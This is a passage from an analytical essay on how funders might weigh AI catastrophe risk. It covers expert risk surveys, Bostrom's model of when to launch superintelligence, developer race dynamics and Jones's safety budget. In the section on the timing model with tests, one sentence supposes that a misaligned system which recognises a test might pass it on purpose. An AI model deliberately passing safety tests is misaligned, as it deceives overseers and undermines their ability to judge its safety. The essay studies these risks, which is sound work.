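which is 4% if r is a quarter and 8% if r is three quarters. The panel's first survey seemed to supply r, because the organisers reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance. But they had actually asked what percentage of panel members would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed that this is a different quantity. Someone might think rapid progress 20% likely, and expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happened and 10% if it didn't. That person should forecast a share of 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%.

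The organisers corrected the wording, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* now mostly gives the 23% as a share of panel members. Since many people probably misread the question, the figure is a poor guide to r. The institute's later survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), is clearer. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, defined as AI that outperforms highly skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at a reasonable cost. If it did arrive, the median date was 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039. People with those expectations can't think the rapid scenario very likely by 2030.

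### How bad a catastrophe has to be

Experts gave far higher estimates in a study published in June 2026, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). The researchers questioned 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers over several rounds. The panel came from 37 countries, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026). The experts estimated that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if organisations took no extra precautions. The average estimate was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. LEAP's median expert put the chance of catastrophe by the same year at no more than 1%.

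Most of the difference probably comes from how catastrophe is defined. Saeri and colleagues counted an event as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or comparable damage to something like democracy. LEAP's definition requires about 800 million deaths. A loss of $100 billion isn't very unusual. If progress is rapid, LEAP's median expert expects victims to report $70 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2031 alone. The 24 percentages also can't be added to get a total risk, because one event could fall under several headings, and the experts never estimated the chance of at least one catastrophe.

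The Delphi study is more useful for comparing risks with each other. The experts also gave estimates for a world in which governments and companies take practical, affordable precautions. Their estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm fell from about 22% to 12% for dangerous capabilities, and from about 17% to 7% for competition between developers. This suggests that experts think precautions would achieve a lot, which is useful for funders to know. But the largest risks also had the most room to fall, and Saeri and colleagues point out that their design can't separate the two explanations. They also left the precautions vague, so each expert may have pictured a different set.

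### What AI researchers said in 2023

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Respondents divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median probability was 10% for "extremely good" and 5% for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

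Optimists and pessimists disagreed less than public debate suggests. About 68% of the researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of those optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Among the pessimists, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance. Funding research as if only one of these extremes were possible would therefore require more confidence than many of the researchers had.

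The mean for extremely bad outcomes was 9%, almost twice the median, because some researchers gave very high figures. An expected-value calculation that gives every respondent equal weight would use the mean. If LEAP's answers are similarly skewed, the estimate of 39 million expected deaths is too low for this reason as well.

The researchers' views on what to fund were more mixed. About 70% wanted society to give safety research a higher priority. Most also thought it an important problem that an advanced AI might do exactly what people ask instead of what they want, but they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on than other problems in AI. They may have doubted that progress was possible yet, or thought the work could wait.

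The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave lower figures. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes how it brought experts and superforecasters together from June to October 2022 to forecast threats to humanity. According to Grace and colleagues, the median AI expert in the tournament gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The estimates side by side show how much the answer depends on the event and on who answers:

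| Event | By | Who answered | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | LEAP experts | 62% |
| Over 1 million deaths, $100 billion lost or similar harm from dangerous AI capabilities | 2030 | Delphi experts | 21.5% |
| AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of people | 2100 | LEAP experts | 2% (slow) to 10% (rapid) |
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction | No date | AI authors | 5% |
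| AI causes human extinction | 2100 | AI experts, 2022 tournament | 3% |
| AI causes human extinction | 2100 | Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | 0.38% |

### Who answers, and how the question is put

Surveys of this kind may attract people who already worry about AI. About 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said he declined because many of the questions were written from the perspective of people who fear extinction. For some questions, respondents had to assume that machines would eventually outperform people at everything. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions mentioned extinction without specifying how it would happen. Margaret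 Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face pointed out that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

Grace's organisation answers the charge of selection bias well. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and that about 95% of those who answered a first question reached the end. Researchers who had barely thought about the social effects of advanced AI gave the same median, 5%, as everyone else, so worried activists can't explain the result. But that match also means the estimates probably involved little analysis, which supports Dietterich's other complaint, that few respondents were carefully analysing the risk.

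Murphy and colleagues had a similar difficulty with LEAP. About 28% of their respondents had ties to effective altruism, a movement that takes AI risk seriously, compared with 14% of the people they invited. Giving those respondents less weight did not meaningfully change the results of the first surveys, which were mostly about AI's progress and use. It might change the answers to the later questions about catastrophe more. Choosing people for their concern about AI does affect the estimates. In a February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders, the median estimate was 25%.

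Wording can matter even more. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, and asked others about the same outcome caused specifically by people's inability to control AI. The median answer was 5% to the general question and 10% to the specific one, even though the specific outcome can't be more likely than the general one. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, describes a more extreme case from 2023. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning.

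AI Impacts replies that this result is surprising and that, to its knowledge, nobody has repeated it. The reply is fair, and AI researchers are more used to probabilities than most people. Still, a risk of 5% and a risk of 1 in 15 million would justify very different budgets, and respondents whose answers could shift between the two because of the answer format can't have had a firm belief about the risk.

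Estimates remain far apart even when people study the question at length. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which 22 people who disagreed about the danger examined it together. The worried group gave a 20% chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%.

### How well forecasters have done so far

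Some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the 172 questions. Forecasters badly underestimated AI. An AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Forecasters also overestimated climate technology, with experts expecting machines to remove 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, when the actual figure was 10,000.

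The errors fit the earlier point that AI advances fastest where nobody has to wait for experiments or build anything. Someone who made the same mistakes about the next few decades would expect powerful AI too late and some of its physical benefits too early. LEAP's members may also expect powerful AI too late. In 2025 their median forecast gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance below 30%. In November 2026 the Lean community certified Alpöge's proof of one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, which was found with Claude.

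That proof also goes beyond the slow scenario, in which humans still make almost all scientific breakthroughs. When the panel's first results came out, the same forum post objected that this scenario was far too ambitious to be the lowest option. In mathematics, at least, it now looks too modest, and a funder should give more weight to the rapid column than the experts' dates for artificial general intelligence would suggest. However, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts for benchmarks at the end of 2025 were close on most tests and clearly too low only on Cybench.

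The tournament's organizers hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term views to trust, but so far it hasn't. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of the long-term risks. Their accuracy so far therefore supports neither the superforecasters' low estimate of extinction risk nor the experts' higher one. The median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but it was no more accurate than simply extending past trends.

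Extrapolating from trends doesn't help estimate the likelihood of an event that has never happened. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) think that even before assigning probabilities, analysts can't list the catastrophes that might occur and tend to imagine only larger versions of past ones. They suggest developing many detailed disaster scenarios, then having people estimate the likelihood and damage of each, as insurers do. Forecasts of benefits have the same problem, since nobody in 1950 could have estimated the probability of gene editing.

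### What a funder can use the numbers for

The surveys are good evidence against certainty in either direction. Estimates from people who know the field well differ by a factor of more than a hundred, but very few groups have a median near zero or near one. The surveys can also show which risks experts consider most serious, if the comparison stays within one survey and one definition. Because the same people answer LEAP's questions repeatedly, changes in their answers are more informative than any single figure. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, LEAP's experts and superforecasters both raised their estimates of how much AI will change society by 2040.

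A funder can test whether the disagreement matters for a particular grant. The safety project in the earlier example had to lower the chance of catastrophe by 5 in 100,000 to match the treatment project. If the risk is 20%, as the worried group in the adversarial collaboration thought, the project has to remove 1 part in 4,000 of it. If the risk is 0.12%, it has to remove 1 part in 24. The funder therefore needs a way of acting on disputed probabilities only when the share of the risk a project could plausibly remove falls between those two fractions. Above that range the project is worth funding on either estimate, and below it on neither.

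## How much risk the benefits could justify, and what delay would buy

If superintelligence would either cure ageing or kill everyone, people have to decide how high a risk of death to accept and how long to wait while safety research lowers it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting, and that very long delays are seldom worthwhile. This conclusion surprised many readers because Bostrom, a philosopher, had earlier argued for making the reduction of existential risk a priority.

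Bostrom reaches that conclusion from a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who exist now or will exist anyway. An impersonal view also counts the lives of possible future people, which can lengthen the justified wait from years to decades or centuries. He left the impersonal analysis for later work.

His starting point is that a world without superintelligence isn't safe either, since about 170,000 people die every day. He compares building superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal".

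### Launching now or never

World life expectancy is about 73 and the median person is a little over 30, so Bostrom gives the average person 40 more years. He supposes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If launching at once has a probability x of killing everybody, it raises life expectancy when

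(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means x has to be below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the limit would drop to 33%. With ten extra years, the difference between the LEAP panel's slow and rapid forecasts for American life expectancy, it would be 20%.

The 97% therefore depends on a cure for ageing, but the limit stays high even if a cure is unlikely, because the possible gain is so large. If success had a 10% chance of bringing 1,400 years and otherwise brought 60, the average would be 194 years and the limit 79%. Doubting that radical life extension is likely therefore isn't enough to dismiss the argument.

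### When to stop waiting

People don't have to choose between now and never. They can wait while researchers make AI safer, although some of them will die in the meantime. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40, or 2.5%) and m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). Let p₀ be the risk of launching today and r the rate at which research reduces it, so that the risk at time t is p = p₀e^(−rt). Bostrom's formula for the expected remaining years of life is

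E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p)/m₁

The first term is the years people live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until then, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times the years that follow. At the best date, a slightly longer wait neither adds nor removes expected years, so the derivative of E is zero. Dividing it by e^(−m₀t) and multiplying by m₁ gives

rp + m₁ = m₀(1 − p)

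The left side is the gain from waiting another year. It consists of the fall in risk, rp, and a small term for the year of ordinary life that people live meanwhile. The right side is the cost: the share of people who die that year, times the chance that a launch would have saved them. Solving for p gives the risk at which to launch, and the waiting time follows:

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

t* = (1/r) × ln(p₀/p*)

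If p₀ is already below p*, launching at once is best. The now-or-never limit of 97% is the value of p* when r is zero, that is, when safety research achieves nothing.

Suppose the risk of a launch starts at 50% and falls continuously at 10% a year. At first, waiting a year removes about five percentage points of risk, while 2.5% of people die, half of whom a launch would have saved, so waiting is clearly worthwhile. Later, each year of waiting removes less risk, and a launch would have been more likely to save the people who die in the meantime. The benefit and harm of waiting balance when the risk reaches 19.4%, after nearly nine and a half years.

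The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give 9.4 years for this case. The small difference arises because Bostrom takes 10% a year to mean that a tenth of the risk disappears over each full year, which is a continuous rate of 10.5%. Some of his other results are:

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
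| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk starts high and research reduces it at a moderate pace. If research is very slow, waiting achieves little, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough. The survey estimates of extinction risk can't be used directly as starting risks in this table, because respondents were estimating the danger from AI that arrives at some future date, after whatever safety work people do by then. The starting risk here is the danger of launching a superintelligence today, which should be higher.

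### What faster safety research buys

If more research doubled the rate at which risk falls, from 10% to 20% a year, p* would drop from 19.4% to 10.8% and the wait would shorten to 7.7 years. People would get a safer launch and get it sooner. The same formulas show what that means for someone alive today:

| | Launch at once | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | None | 9.5 years | 7.7 years |
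| Share of people who die waiting | 0% | 21% | 17% |
| Risk at launch | 50% | 19% | 11% |
| Chance of reaching the good outcome | 50% | 64% | 74% |
| Expected remaining years of life | 700 | 899 | 1,038 |

Doubling the rate would give the long life to an additional one in ten people. That is an enormous benefit, even to a funder who cares only about people alive now and wants superintelligence as soon as possible. Doubling the budget might not double the rate, though, because that depends on how productive the research is.

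If a single discovery instead halved the starting risk and research continued at the original pace, it would still be best to launch at a risk of 19.4%, because p* doesn't depend on p₀. Reaching that level would take only two and a half years. Existing people would have 1,062 expected years, slightly more than if the rate had doubled. But the chance that the launch kills everyone would be no lower than without the discovery, because people would have used all of the extra safety to launch sooner.

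Binder also warned in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) that spreading safety techniques "may not always reduce existential risk", because actors who value their own survival should be willing to take bigger gambles than would be best for humanity. A funder who cares most about future generations therefore has a reason to prefer research that keeps producing improvements, or that persuades developers to demand lower risk before launching.

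### Impatience, better lives and caution

Bostrom then adds three complications. A discount rate gives less weight to years further in the future. A quality factor counts life after a successful launch as better than life now. A utility function represents risk aversion by making each extra year add slightly less value than the one before, since few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them immediately.

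The table adds these in turn for a starting risk of 50% that falls by a tenth each year. The last column shows the highest risk at which launching is still better than never launching, if research achieves nothing.

| Assumptions | Wait | Risk at launch | Limit without safety progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 9.4 years | 19% | 97% |
| With a 3% discount rate | 11.3 years | 15% | 44% |
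| And life twice as good afterwards | 6.7 years | 25% | 72% |
| And caution about gambles | 8.4 years | 21% | 61% |

The best waiting time changes by only a few years, because it depends mainly on how fast the risk is falling compared with how fast people are dying. The limit without progress changes much more. A discount rate that many economists would consider ordinary cuts it by more than half, which makes it an unreliable number to use in an argument about whether to build superintelligence.

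Even a much better future justifies only limited extra risk. If life after the launch were ten times as good as now, the best wait would still be 4.1 years. If it were infinitely good, with the 3% discount rate and the risk falling by a tenth each year, it would be best to wait until the risk fell to 34%. This is because a better future makes it more important to succeed at all, as well as to succeed soon. Expecting a utopia is therefore not enough alone to justify opposing a delay, as long as the delay is making success more likely.

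### Moving fast and then pausing

The calculations so far assume that the risk falls at a steady rate. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once developers have a system that is ready to launch, because researchers could then study the system itself, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. In his fuller model, the risk falls by 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after that point and by 25% a year for the next year. The rate then slows to 5% or 10% a year for five years, and to 2% a year after that.

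Those first 1.3 years remove almost half of the risk. If the risk fell by 10% a year, the same reduction would take more than six years. If artificial general intelligence (AGI) is five years away and the risk falls 10% a year until then, the best pause after it arrives is about four months for a starting risk of 20% and 1.3 years for one of 50%. If people could also choose when AGI arrived, it would often be best to build it sooner and pause for longer, an approach Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". With a 50% starting risk, the best choice would be to build it immediately and pause for about four years.

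This advice depends on the burst of progress early in the pause, whose size Bostrom chose for illustration. Researchers learn more from a working system than from guessing about one. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the limits of testing weaker systems, the early part of the pause would remove much less risk, and hurrying towards it would be a mistake. A funder who finds the plan plausible should want researchers to prepare the tests and tools in advance, because a pause of a few months would leave little time to invent them.

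Another version of the model includes tests. The system's risk could be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, all equally likely, and the system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk. The average risk starts at 50%. If we ignore safety work done before the first test, a pass would lower the estimate to about 20% and a failure would raise it to about 80%. The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. As Bostrom points out, this plan is useful only if decision-makers act on the results. The tests must also be accurate, and a misaligned system that recognised a test might pass it on purpose.

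### Medicine, age and the cost of waiting

The harm from waiting comes from ordinary deaths, so medical progress without superintelligence would reduce it. Suppose better medicine halved the death rate in the main example, from 2.5% to 1.25% a year. The best risk at launch would drop from 19% to 10%, almost the same as if safety research had doubled its pace, and the wait would lengthen to 15.6 years. A treatment for ageing would therefore give safety researchers more time, even though benefit research and safety research usually compete for money.

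In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a commenter complained that Bostrom models safety progress in great detail but never estimates how likely longevity treatments are. The omission matters because he accepts that a breakthrough could considerably postpone the best launch date. Bostrom agreed that work on longevity would justify a longer wait, but noted that progress has been slow. He also thinks AI short of superintelligence might speed up that progress, which is another reason to pause late instead of early.

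The best launch date also differs from person to person. If the risk started at 50% and fell 10% a year, someone with eight years left would want to launch immediately, while someone with 60 years left would wait 13 years. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst-off favours an earlier launch, since people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. He rejects the view that the young should come first because a person who has had 70 good years has already had a fair share. He argues that extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly when they come with illness and loneliness, which a successful superintelligence would remove.

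### Counting future generations

In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom took an impersonal view and reached a very different conclusion, which he recalls in the new paper: even very long delays can be best if they lower existential risk. Suppose a good future would last a billion years. A delay of ten million years would lose 1% of it, and cutting the risk of losing all of it by one percentage point would be worth at least as much.

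In the timing model, an impersonal view changes what waiting costs. Deaths no longer drive the result, because later generations can enjoy the future too. What matters is the chance that something else, such as a nuclear war, destroys humanity's prospects before the launch. If that chance is b a year, the best time to launch is when p = b/(b + r). With the same starting risk of 50%, falling 10% a year, the results are:

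| Who counts and what waiting costs | Risk at launch | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Existing people, of whom 2.5% die each year | 19% | 9.5 years |
| All generations, with a 1% yearly risk from other causes | 9% | 17 years |
| All generations, with a 0.1% yearly risk | 1% | 39 years |
| All generations, with no other risk and a billion good years ahead | 1 in 100 million | 177 years |

Even on an impersonal view, the best wait is finite, and it may be under twenty years if other dangers are serious and superintelligence would remove them. Binder, who compared the same two kinds of risk, was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent "could turn out to be a rational gamble for humanity". But in every row of the table, the best wait is longer than when only existing people count, so someone who takes future generations seriously has more reason to fund safety research and to give it time.

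Most people probably care about existing people most and future generations somewhat. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* modeled this by supposing that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth of its value each year, this moved the launch from eight months away to 11 years away. The risk at launch fell from about 19% to 6%, while expected lifespans dropped only from 1,120 years to 1,008. The method is crude, as the commenter admits, because it fixes the size of the sacrifice regardless of what it achieves. Still, it shows that people living now could make the launch much safer by giving up a small share of their life expectancy.

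### If AI brings wealth more than long life

In "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024), Charles Jones asked how long society should run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, the best length of time depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If AI also lowers mortality, the total risk worth taking is much greater.

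An invented example shows why. Suppose a year of life at today's level of consumption is worth 6 units, and AI would make everyone 50 times richer. If a year's value is 6 + ln c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's level, it would rise to 9.9, and people could accept a one-off risk of death of up to 39% (1 − 6/9.9). If the value is instead 7 − 1/c, it would rise to only 6.98, and the limit would be 14%. The first extra dollar is worth the same under both formulas, but under the second, no amount of wealth could raise a year's value above 7.

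If AI also halves the death rate, and so doubles life expectancy, the limits rise to 70% and 57%. They rise because extra years of life keep their value, while extra consumption matters less to people who are already rich.

A person who expects AI to bring mainly material abundance should therefore accept much less risk than one who expects it to defeat ageing. The LEAP forecasters' views support caution, because they expected rapid AI progress to make people richer but hardly change their satisfaction with their lives. Houlden (2024) extended Jones's model to include growth without AI and safety progress during a pause. Both additions favour a temporary pause, because growth without AI reduces the income lost by waiting and safety progress reduces the risk.

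### Consent and the people who bear the risk

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström attacks the ethics of Bostrom's paper. He argues that most people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives, and would be appalled by a large chance of extinction in exchange for a thousand years of life. He also thinks developers should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they launch a superintelligence, and he considers it shockingly elitist that the paper doesn't discuss consent.

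Bostrom answered a similar objection on the forum. A patient decides whether to have an operation, but someone else can work out the odds to help the patient choose. His analysis can likewise inform the decision about AI, whoever ought to make it. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but the analogy supports Häggström's point about using it. A surgeon who has worked out that an operation would be good for a patient still needs the patient's agreement. Developing advanced AI would similarly need the agreement of eight billion people, who disagree about the risk and have different amounts of time left to live.

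Häggström is guessing about what most people want. One commenter cited some evidence against his guess, a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people, asked in the plainest way, didn't judge human extinction to be uniquely bad. That doesn't show they would accept a one-in-five chance of it. Asking people directly about such trade-offs would be cheap, and both sides need the answers.

Critics also objected to leaving out future people. One argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked humanity's survival on a slim hope of immortality. Bostrom replied that he doesn't consider the person-affecting view the whole truth, only one of several ethical theories that each get some weight in an imagined "moral parliament". He added that governments act more as if they serve existing citizens than as if they serve everyone who might ever live. His critic accepted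 that but pointed out that caring less about future people is very different from not caring at all whether there are any. The critic has the stronger argument, because even the modest sacrifice in the earlier calculation changes the best date by a decade.

Another commenter compared a 97% chance that everyone dies with killing 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Life expectancy is the same either way, and almost everybody would find the second monstrous. Bostrom answered that 97% is only the point at which life expectancy stops rising, and that calling it "acceptable" would be misleading. He also sees a moral difference between killing people by lottery and allowing technology to advance. His first answer is right about the model, so nobody should quote 97% as a risk that society ought to take.

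The calculations also assume that everyone would share the benefits. If only 3,000 billionaires got the 1,400 years, average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours, though everyone would still face the risk of extinction. Bostrom sets aside most questions about who benefits. Some commenters worried about outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI. If a failed launch led to 1,400 years of life as bad as the years after a successful launch would be good, the now-or-never limit would fall from 97% to 49%. Research on who will control advanced AI and who will get its medicines would therefore help determine how much risk is worth taking.

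### When nobody can choose the pace

These models have a single decision-maker who picks a date, and Bostrom stresses that no such person exists. He lists many ways an attempt to pause could backfire. Development might move to less careful countries or into secret military projects. Better chips and algorithms could accumulate during the pause and cause a sudden jump in capabilities when it ended. A temporary ban might also become permanent. A commenter replied that several of these describe a pause that failed, so they are weak objections to one that worked. That is true, but a funder has to consider how likely a pause is to work or fail.

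Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead on extra safety work. Such a pause needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that current leads are a few months, while many of the pauses in his model last more than a year. A pause longer than the lead would require rivals or governments to agree.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, explains why the danger alone may not slow a race. Suppose two developers each have a system with a probability q of causing a catastrophe that costs both of them D. If it works, the first to deploy wins a prize V and the other gets nothing. A developer that expects its rival to deploy can compare two payoffs:

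Deploy first: (1 − q)V − qD

Let the rival deploy first: −qD

Deploying first is worth (1 − q)V more than coming second, regardless of D. With q at 20%, V at 100 and D at 1,000, deploying first is worth −120 and coming second is worth −200. Both developers would prefer that neither deployed, which is worth 0, yet each deploys. Tan calls the range of conditions in which this happens the "suicide region" and finds that it grows as the catastrophe gets worse. Tan also expects that smaller disasters would not slow the race, because the prize for winning would remain.

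The result holds only if the catastrophe is equally likely and equally bad whoever deploys, the winner takes nearly everything, and each side expects the other to go ahead. If breakthroughs spread quickly, as LeCun predicts, a developer would lose much less by coming second. Tan also cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint can be stable if the developers choose before the race begins and the danger exceeds the advantage of being first. Work on agreements, and on ways to check that rivals are keeping them, is therefore more useful early.

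Tan's remedies change developers' payoffs. Developers could promise to share the prize, which would make winning less important, or governments could make whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for the damage. Nobody could collect damages after human extinction, as Tan acknowledges, so liability would have to deter developers beforehand.

Safety research keeps much of its value even if nobody can delay the launch. Suppose competition fixes the date at five years from now and the risk starts at 50%. If research lowers the risk at a continuous rate of 10% a year, it would be 30% at launch, and doubling the rate would bring it down to 18%. If the launch were a year away, the same doubling would reduce the risk at launch from 45% to 41%. In a race, the most useful methods are ones that researchers can finish in time and that developers can adopt without falling behind.

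## How much research on each outcome is worth paying for

Bostrom's timing model shows the benefits of faster safety research but not its cost. To set a budget, a funder has to measure both in the same unit. Economists usually do this by looking at what people pay to avoid small risks of death, and they can value safety research and medical research the same way.

### The price of a small risk

Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die that year. Economists call that $10 million the value of a statistical life. The US Environmental Protection Agency, which gives this example, adds that the figure is not what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death.

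Researchers estimate the value of a statistical life from surveys and from behaviour, such as the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation currently uses $14.2 million. Agencies don't always apply the method. In January 2026 the EPA stopped using it for two air pollutants, according to The Daily Beast (2026). The method is least reliable for large risks, because someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death may not have $1 million to avoid a 1 in 10 chance.

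### Jones's rule for a safety budget

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) is the best-known attempt to apply this method to AI. Jones assumes that companies will build advanced AI. If a life is valued at $10 million, a 1% risk of extinction costs each American $100,000, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). That $100,000 is the most each person should pay to remove the risk entirely, but research might remove only a little of it.

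In Jones's model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing the risk, and the danger comes once, at the end of the period. They have chosen the best budget when the last dollar does as much good by lowering the risk as it would have done as consumption. This gives

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here s is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, so the left side is safety spending divided by consumption. The risk is δ, and the effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which δ falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of a person's remaining life, v, is measured in years of consumption. Americans each consume about $56,000 a year, so a value of $10 million makes v about 180.

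For a cautious estimate, Jones sets η at 0.01 and δ at 1%:

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

That is about $1,000 per person. At that level, raising the budget by 1% costs $10 and removes one ten-thousandth of a 1% risk, or one chance in a million, which is also worth $10 at $10 million a life. For 330 million Americans, the budget comes to $330 billion. Since v counts single years of consumption, this is 1.8% of one year's consumption, or 0.18% a year if people spread the cost over a decade.

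### From 1.8% to 15.8%

The effectiveness of spending should fall as the budget grows, so Jones's full model uses a curve:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

With no spending, the risk is δ₀. Spending x can remove at most a fraction φ of that risk, and α sets how quickly the risk falls as x rises. In the baseline case, the risk is 1%, half of it is removable, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, lowering the risk to 0.75%. The baseline also assumes that the danger is ten years away and gives no weight to future generations.

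Jones finds that the best budget is then 15.8% of GDP a year, which reduces the risk to 0.67%. If the starting risk is 0.5%, the best budget is 8.3%. Giving some weight to future generations raises the baseline figure to 29.5%. He also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the other inputs. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations. In 33%, it was best to spend nothing because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. According to Gilson (2026), Jones concludes that the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

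The percentages of GDP are too high for the assumptions behind them. In the baseline case, spending a year's GDP costs $85,000 per person and lowers the risk of death by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth only $25,000. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years would cost 1.58 years of GDP, yet Jones himself estimates that removing all of the removable risk would be worth 60% of one year's GDP.

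The problem seems to be a mismatch of units. The model measures spending as a share of ten years' income but compares it with a value of life in single years of consumption, which makes the benefit look ten times too large. With matching units, each of Jones's percentages belongs to a starting risk ten times higher:

| Starting risk | Jones's best yearly budget | With matching units |
|---|---|---|
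| 0.5% | 8.3% of GDP | Nothing |
| 1% | 15.8% | Nothing |
| 2% | 23.2% | Nothing |
| 5% | Not given | 8.3% |
| 10% | Not given | 15.8% |
| 20% | Not given | 23.2% |

Under Jones's baseline assumptions about effectiveness, spending 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile once the risk reaches about 2.6%. His recommendation still holds at the 5% median from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, but not at the 1% he presents as conservative. The correction would also greatly increase the share of simulations in which spending nothing is best.

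### The comparison with Covid-19

Jones also draws on the pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP by limiting economic activity in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large, so similar spending might be reasonable.

He acknowledges that the pandemic was short and that nobody has shown 4% was the right amount. In earlier work with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, he estimated that people would have paid 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether. But people who stayed at home had good reason to think it would protect them, while a funder of safety research knows much less about what the money will achieve. Research spending, unlike lost output, is also limited by the number of qualified researchers. Four per cent of American GDP is over $1.2 trillion a year, and only around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, so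 there would be far too few qualified researchers to spend it on.

Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, makes a similar objection in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* He points out that Covid-19 clearly caused individual deaths and that the costs of responding to it were well defined, whereas the risk from AI is more speculative and what to invest in is less clear. Climate change may be a closer parallel, although its trends are more predictable than AI's and its disasters more concrete. Lashkari cites an estimate that the United States spends 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP on climate change.

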